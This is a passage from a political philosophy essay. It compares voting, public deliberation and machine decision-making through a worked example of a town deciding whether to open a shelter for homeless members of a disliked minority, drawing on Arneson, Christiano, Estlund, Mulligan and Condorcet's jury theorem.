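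A suitable experiment might ask groups whether to place housing for a disliked minority in their area. Researchers would first measure hostility privately, then randomly assign each group to a moderated discussion, a machine that mediates, a machine that predicts members' preferences and combines them, or a simple vote. They would then compare the decisions and measure hostility again, perhaps also months later. Some groups would need to include members of the minority and others exclude them, because their presence may affect how both the machines and the discussions work.

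Such an experiment would have to be large. If groups using one method chose to exclude the minority about half the time, an experiment with 75 groups per method could reliably detect only a difference of about 23 percentage points or more. It would also be hard to make the stakes real without asking members of a minority to let strangers vote on where they may live. And the researchers would have to decide what counts as a better result before comparing the methods, because a method that produced more agreement might do so by excluding the minority more often.

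## Whether the outcome would be better, and by what standard

Comparing deliberation with a machine requires a standard for judging their decisions, and "better" can mean at least four things. A better decision may satisfy more preferences, or more of the preferences that deserve to count. It may come closer to what is right, whatever people prefer. Or the group may have reached it in a way that people have reason to accept. These standards can conflict when many people are hostile to a few.

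### A town votes on a shelter

Suppose a town of 1,000 adults, all with a vote, is deciding whether to open a night shelter. Forty homeless people would sleep there, all from an ethnic minority that most residents dislike. The table shows how much utility each person would gain or lose, on a common scale.

| | Number | Practical effect on each | Effect of hostility on each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homeless people | 40 | +20 (a bed) | 0 |
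| Hostile residents | 560 | −0.5 (noise) | −1.5 |
| Other residents | 400 | +0.25 (fewer people sleeping in doorways) | 0 |

If every preference counts, opening the shelter changes the total by 800 + 100 − 1,120 = −220, so the town should reject it. A vote would also reject it, by 560 to 440, although voting ignores how strongly people feel, as it did with the demeaning joke. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey showed that voting maximises total utility if each vote is weighted in proportion to the voter's stake. With the figures in the table, a homeless person's vote would then count ten times as much as a hostile resident's.

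If hostility doesn't count, opening the shelter raises the total by 620, so the town should open it.

To judge the decision independently of preferences, we need a moral premise. Suppose a town has a duty to give a bed to anyone who would otherwise sleep outdoors in winter, as long as the burden on others is small. The town should then open the shelter, which the filtered total also supports. If the noise burden were 1.7 units for each hostile resident, the filtered total would be 900 − 952 = −52, which counts against opening the shelter, but the duty would still apply if that burden is small.

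Whether people have reason to accept the procedure depends on how the town decides. Here are three ways it might decide. In the first, the town votes and rejects the shelter. In the second, a public discussion persuades 70 of the hostile residents to drop their hostility and vote for the shelter, although they still expect noise. The shelter passes by 510 to 490. In the third, a machine that ignores hostility opens the shelter without asking anyone.

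| | A vote rejects the shelter | A vote after discussion opens it | A machine opens it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total if every preference counts | Better than opening, by 220 | Worse than rejecting, by 115 | Worse than rejecting, by 220 |
| Total if hostility doesn't count | Worse than opening, by 620 | Better than rejecting, by 620 | Better than rejecting, by 620 |
| Duty to house the homeless | Broken | Fulfilled | Fulfilled |
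| Everyone had an equal say | Yes | Yes | No |

None of the three does best by every standard. The discussion looks good here because it changed enough minds. If it had persuaded only 50 people, the town would have rejected the shelter by 510 to 490. The machine lacks a mandate but otherwise looks good because its designers programmed it to ignore hostility, and it would have rejected the shelter if it had counted every preference.

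### Judging procedures by their results

Arneson (2019), in *Reconsidering Nondemocratic Political Regimes*, defends instrumentalism, the view that a society should have whichever political system produces the best results, judged by impartial moral principles. He supports democracy because he thinks it usually produces better results than the alternatives, and he denies that anyone has a basic right to a vote.

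Arneson imagines five strangers roped together on a steep mountain. Three are experienced climbers and two have never climbed. The two beginners want an equal vote on the route, since the decision affects everyone equally. Arneson thinks they have no right to one if their votes would put the others in danger. In his view this isn't paternalism, because the climbers restrict the beginners for the sake of the whole party. If the beginners could untie themselves and go their own way without endangering anybody else, he would let them.

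If a machine reliably made better decisions than a town meeting, the hostile residents would similarly have no right to vote on the shelter. They might even have a duty to obey the machine. In another of Arneson's examples, refugees are drowning off a beach, and only the trained lifeguards can organise the sunbathers to rescue them effectively. He argues that the sunbathers' duty to help includes a duty to follow the lifeguards' orders.

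But a procedure has results beyond the decisions it makes. Arneson points out that experts might write better laws and still leave people worse off, if sharing in government makes citizens more public-spirited and more willing to cooperate. A machine that imposed the shelter might leave the homeless people with angrier neighbours than a narrow vote would have. Arneson therefore denies that experts have a right to rule either. Their competence matters only if giving them power would improve the results overall.

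Instrumentalism also needs a standard for judging results, which Arneson deliberately leaves open. It might be people's well-being, their share of resources or how far they relate to one another as equals. The claim that a machine gets better results is therefore incomplete until somebody chooses a standard, and in the shelter example that choice can reverse the conclusion.

Arneson says of a neutral test for moral competence in people that "we do not have a clue how to construct such a test", and testing a machine is no easier. An exam can identify people who are good at forecasting or at working out how to achieve a goal, but those skills can be used for bad goals as well as good ones. A machine might predict noise levels and heating bills perfectly and still give hateful preferences full weight.

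### Equality and the right to a say

The philosopher Thomas Christiano argues that democracy is valuable apart from its results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Democracy* traces his argument to three ideas: that a society should advance everyone's interests equally, that people are biased and often wrong about their own and other people's interests, and that people need to be able to see that others are treating them as equals. When people disagree about how to run the society they share, giving them an equal say treats them as equals in a way everyone can recognise, which Christiano calls public equality.

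A machine might weigh everyone's interests equally without anyone being able to tell. If it decided against the shelter, a homeless man would have to trust that it had been fair. Its owners could help by publishing the calculation, but residents would still disagree about the weights, and Christiano's argument is about what to do when people disagree in this way.

Public equality also limits what a majority may do. If a vote openly treats some citizens as inferiors, it loses the authority that came from treating everyone as equals. Christiano's reasoning extends these limits to basic liberties and arguably to an economic minimum. If a bed in winter is part of that minimum, the vote of 560 to 440 has no authority over the homeless people, even though each of them had a vote. He also thinks a majority's authority over a group is in doubt if the group loses every vote, even when the majority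 means well. So an equal vote doesn't guarantee that the losers have reason to accept the result.

The philosopher Niko Kolodny bases his case for democracy on the value of having no social superiors. He objects to some people having more power or authority than others, and to some receiving more of the consideration everyone is due. Political power matters especially because it includes the power to use force, which usually determines who gets other kinds of power. If a mayor or a company could adjust the machine's weights, they would be the residents' superiors in this sense, however well the machine treated everyone.

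Arneson notes that Kolodny's view requires equal influence but doesn't require anyone to have any. A random process that no citizen controlled would satisfy it, because everyone's influence would be zero. A machine that nobody could alter might satisfy it too, but then nobody could correct the machine's mistakes.

For his main objection, Arneson imagines a permanent Protestant majority in mid-twentieth-century Northern Ireland passing laws that subordinate Catholics, who keep their votes and freedom of speech. This society is democratic but rigidly hierarchical, so anyone who cares about social equality should rank it very low. If no democratic government would treat Catholics as equals and an undemocratic one would, Arneson thinks Kolodny's ideal of social equality could favour the undemocratic one. Kolodny could reply that its rulers would themselves be superiors. Arneson accepts this but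 thinks their superiority could be a smaller evil than the subordination of every Catholic to every Protestant.

### Why knowing better is not enough

The philosopher David Estlund agrees with Arneson that political decisions can be right or wrong and that results matter, but like Christiano, he denies that better judgement gives anybody a right to rule. He calls rule by those who know best *epistocracy*. *Estlund on Epistocracy* (2012) sets out the usual argument for it: political questions have true answers, a small elite knows them, and those who know should rule. Many democrats deny one of the first two claims, but Estlund rejects the third.

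In *Democratic Authority*, Estlund (2007) objects, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" For example, even if the pope knew God's will, it wouldn't follow that Catholics may coerce atheists on the basis of Catholic doctrine, because atheists can reasonably doubt that the pope knows it. Estlund therefore requires a justification for political power that is acceptable from every "qualified" point of view, including some that are mistaken. In Cato Unbound's *expert/boss fallacy* (2006), he applies this requirement to a proposal to give economists extra votes. His argument needs only that a citizen could reasonably doubt the economists, and he doesn't say whether there are strong reasons to doubt them.

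Estlund gives no weight to objections from people who think their race has a right to rule others, or who simply want to subordinate other people. The hostile residents therefore couldn't object to the machine on the ground that it protects a minority they want to keep down. But a resident who suspected that the machine's makers had biased it could object, and so could a homeless man whose family had suffered because of official records.

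Estlund also explains why fairness isn't enough. A coin toss would treat everyone equally, since no one could affect the result, and it would cost much less than an election. Hardly anyone would accept it as a way to make laws, so he concludes that democracy must owe some of its authority to making better decisions than chance would. He compares democracy to trial by jury, where a jailer who privately thinks the jury got it wrong still shouldn't free the prisoner, but wouldn't be bound by the verdict if juries decided at random. For Estlund, a democratic decision is binding, within limits, because democracy is the most reliable of the procedures that all qualified points of view can accept. A resident may therefore have to respect the vote against the shelter even if she still thinks it unjust.

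This does not exclude machines in principle. In Cato Unbound's *On Bosses* (2006), Estlund says that the question "What makes you boss?" sometimes has a satisfactory answer. People let machines count ballots because anyone who doubts the count can check it by hand. They could similarly come to trust a machine that forecast noise levels if its past forecasts were accurate. It is much harder to see what record could show that the machine was right to ignore hostility, because residents disagree about which decisions would count as successes.

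The economist Bryan Caplan replied that a majority bosses people around as much as a panel of experts does. The philosopher Jason Brennan, quoted in Bet On It's *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet*, goes further. He agrees that expertise doesn't entitle anyone to power, but argues that incompetent or unreasonable people should not have power over others. The homeless people could put Estlund's own question to the 560 hostile voters. Estlund can answer that equal voting, unlike rule by a chosen group, requires no disputed judgement about who knows best. But his view seems to treat hostility unevenly, because hostile residents can't use their hostility as an objection to a political system but can still act on it when they vote.

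A compromise would let a machine narrow the choice and leave the decision to the voters. The philosopher Anne Jeffrey defends something similar for expert institutions, which she thinks should issue only directives that give citizens several workable options. A machine might rule out leaving anyone on the street, then let the town choose between one shelter with 40 beds, four houses with ten beds each, or rented rooms. The hostile residents could still vote for the option that kept the minority furthest away, and whoever ruled out rejecting the housing altogether would already have made the most important decision.

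### Whether politics has correct answers

These views all depend on what a vote is for. In *Social Choice or Collective Decision-making*, Mulligan distinguishes two kinds of group decision. When friends with different tastes choose a restaurant, none of them is mistaken, and the group should aim to treat everyone fairly. When doctors disagree about which treatment will save a patient, there is a correct answer, and the group should aim to find it. If ignoring one doctor's opinion gives the patient the best chance, that doctor has no legitimate complaint.

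Mulligan thinks that most, and perhaps all, political disputes are more like the doctors' disagreement. Even when a town is divided over whether to fund its library or start a ballet company, residents may begin to ask which would make people happier, and that question has an answer. People who argue about abortion think their opponents are wrong, not that they have different tastes. Research also suggests that many people vote for what they think is best for the country rather than what would benefit them.

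Residents could vote against the shelter for different kinds of reasons. One might dislike the minority and not want them nearby. Another might believe the shelter will increase burglary, and a third that the town owes nothing to people who can't pay rent. The first resident is expressing a preference, while the other two hold beliefs that could be false. If the vote is meant to find the right answer, the first resident has contributed no evidence about what it is.

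Aiming for the correct answer can also justify very unequal votes. Under standard assumptions, including that people judge independently, the best rule for a choice between two options gives each person a weight of log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the chance that the person is right. Mulligan considers two junior doctors who are each right 70% of the time and a specialist who is right 85% of the time. The juniors have a weight of about 0.85 each and the specialist has 1.73, which is more than the juniors have together, so the group should always follow the specialist. This is only slightly better than majority voting, which would be right 84.7% of the time.

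The formula gives a negative weight to anyone who is right less than half the time. If prejudice made a resident right about the minority only 45% of the time, the best rule would count his vote for the opposite side. That might improve the decisions, but people would have very little reason to accept such a procedure. To use the formula, somebody would also have to know how often each resident was right about questions of justice, and so would already need a way to answer those questions.

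Mulligan answers the worry about disagreement by arguing that people can share a goal as "thin" as justice without agreeing on what justice requires. This is enough to make their dispute one about the truth, but it doesn't show how to measure anyone's reliability. He also allows that some values may be incommensurable, so that no correct answer exists. A commander who can save either Chartres cathedral or some of his soldiers may face such a choice, and so might a town with enough money for either a shelter or its only library. If so, any precise scores a machine gave the two options would be arbitrary.

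### When many voters find the right answer

Large groups can be good at finding the correct answer when there is one. By Condorcet's jury theorem, the majority of 101 independent voters who are each right with probability 0.55 is right about 84% of the time. With 1,001 voters, it is right more than 99.9% of the time. But if a shared prejudice lowers each voter's probability of being right to 0.45, the majority of 101 is right only about 16% of the time, and the majority of 1,001 less than 0.1% of the time. A machine that accurately added up the same 1,001 opinions would be wrong just as often.

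Voters also influence one another. Suppose 101 people copy their opinions from three newspapers, with about a third following each. If each newspaper is right 55% of the time, the majority is right about 57% of the time, because there are only three independent opinions. A shared prejudice also makes the majority less reliable. Suppose each voter has a 55% chance of being right on 70% of questions, but a common prejudice lowers that chance to 45% on the other 30%. A majority of 101 is then right about 64% of the time overall, and adding voters can never raise this above 70%.

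Estlund (2009), in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, says there are "fatal obstacles" to applying the jury theorem to democracy. He bases his more modest hopes on discussion, in which people can correct one another's reasoning.

The political theorist Hélène Landemore offers a different reason for confidence in large groups, based on a theorem by the economists Lu Hong and Scott Page. It holds that a random group of problem-solvers typically does better than a group of the best individual ones. The best tend to think alike and get stuck in the same places, while a more varied group is likely to include someone who can see a way forward. A nurse, a bus driver and a man who has slept rough might together find a better site for the shelter than three planners would. Critics dispute both the theorem and Landemore's use of it. The theorem also assumes that everyone agrees on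 what counts as a better solution, but a hostile resident may use their knowledge of the town to keep the shelter out.

Franz Dietrich and Christian List (2026), in *Collective Intelligence through Aggregation*, report that not every method of combining opinions is good at tracking the truth, and that taking the median works reasonably well. Suppose five residents estimate that a shelter would cause 0, 0, 1, 2 and 50 extra burglaries a year. The average is 10.6, but the median is 1, so one hostile exaggeration has little effect on the median. If three of the five exaggerate, the median is wrong too.

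### How each method corrects a society's mistakes

When most people share a prejudice, no method that relies on their present opinions is likely to get the right answer, so it matters how easily each method's decisions can be corrected later. A preference-learning machine has an advantage because it could respond as soon as opinions changed, without waiting for an election. But a machine that acts only on current preferences may prevent the experience that would change them.

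Suppose that if the shelter opened, hostility would fade by a fifth each year, as it did in the town that refused to expel a family. If we count every preference, the gains and losses would be as follows.

| Year | Loss from hostility | Change in the total that year | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 840 | −220 | −220 |
| 2 | 672 | −52 | −272 |
| 3 | 538 | +82 | −190 |
| 4 | 430 | +190 | 0 |
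| 5 | 344 | +276 | +276 |

The town would break even after four years and gain every year after that. But a machine that looked only at current preferences would find a loss of 220 in the first year and reject the shelter. Nobody would meet the new neighbours, so the prejudice would persist, and the next year the machine would accurately measure the same loss and reject the shelter again. Designers could have the machine predict how opinions would change, or run a trial to find out. They would then face Russell's question of whether to serve people's present or future selves.

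Telling the machine to ignore hostility avoids this problem, but its list of harmful preferences may reflect the prejudices of its time, as the 1950s planner's might have. A machine with that planner's list fixed in place would have gone on ignoring gay men's wishes even after Parliament partly decriminalised sex between men in England and Wales in 1967. Arneson suggests that rulers with a particular theory of justice could admit that it is probably wrong in places and stay open to argument. But he also notes that a regime with a weak hold on power may use repression to keep it. The machine's owners could likewise promise to revise its rules and then find reasons not to.

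Deliberation gives people who lose a vote regular opportunities to reopen the question, but to use them they must still believe the majority was wrong. If the jury theorem's assumptions held, a large majority would almost certainly be right, so each dissenter should conclude that he was mistaken, and British reformers in the 1950s would have had to give up. Estlund's view is better suited to correcting mistakes, because it requires the losers to respect the decision but not to believe it is right.

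People who suffer from a mistake are often the first to recognise it. The American philosopher John Dewey argued that even experts need to consult the public to learn where the problems are. Power also matters. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, African Americans secured many more benefits from the state after they regained the vote in 1965. A machine could take account of a group's needs even if the majority had not given its members the vote, but only if the machine's designers included those people in the data and gave their needs some weight.

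Swiss men's votes on women's suffrage show how slowly a democracy may correct itself when the people it harms cannot vote. In 1959, about two-thirds of the men who voted refused to let women vote in national elections. In 1971, about two-thirds agreed. A machine that had learned only from male voters would have made the same mistake in 1959. In April 1990, men in the small canton of Appenzell Innerrhoden voted to keep excluding women from cantonal votes, even though they had had decades to hear the arguments. Later that year, the Federal Supreme Court ordered the canton to let women take part.
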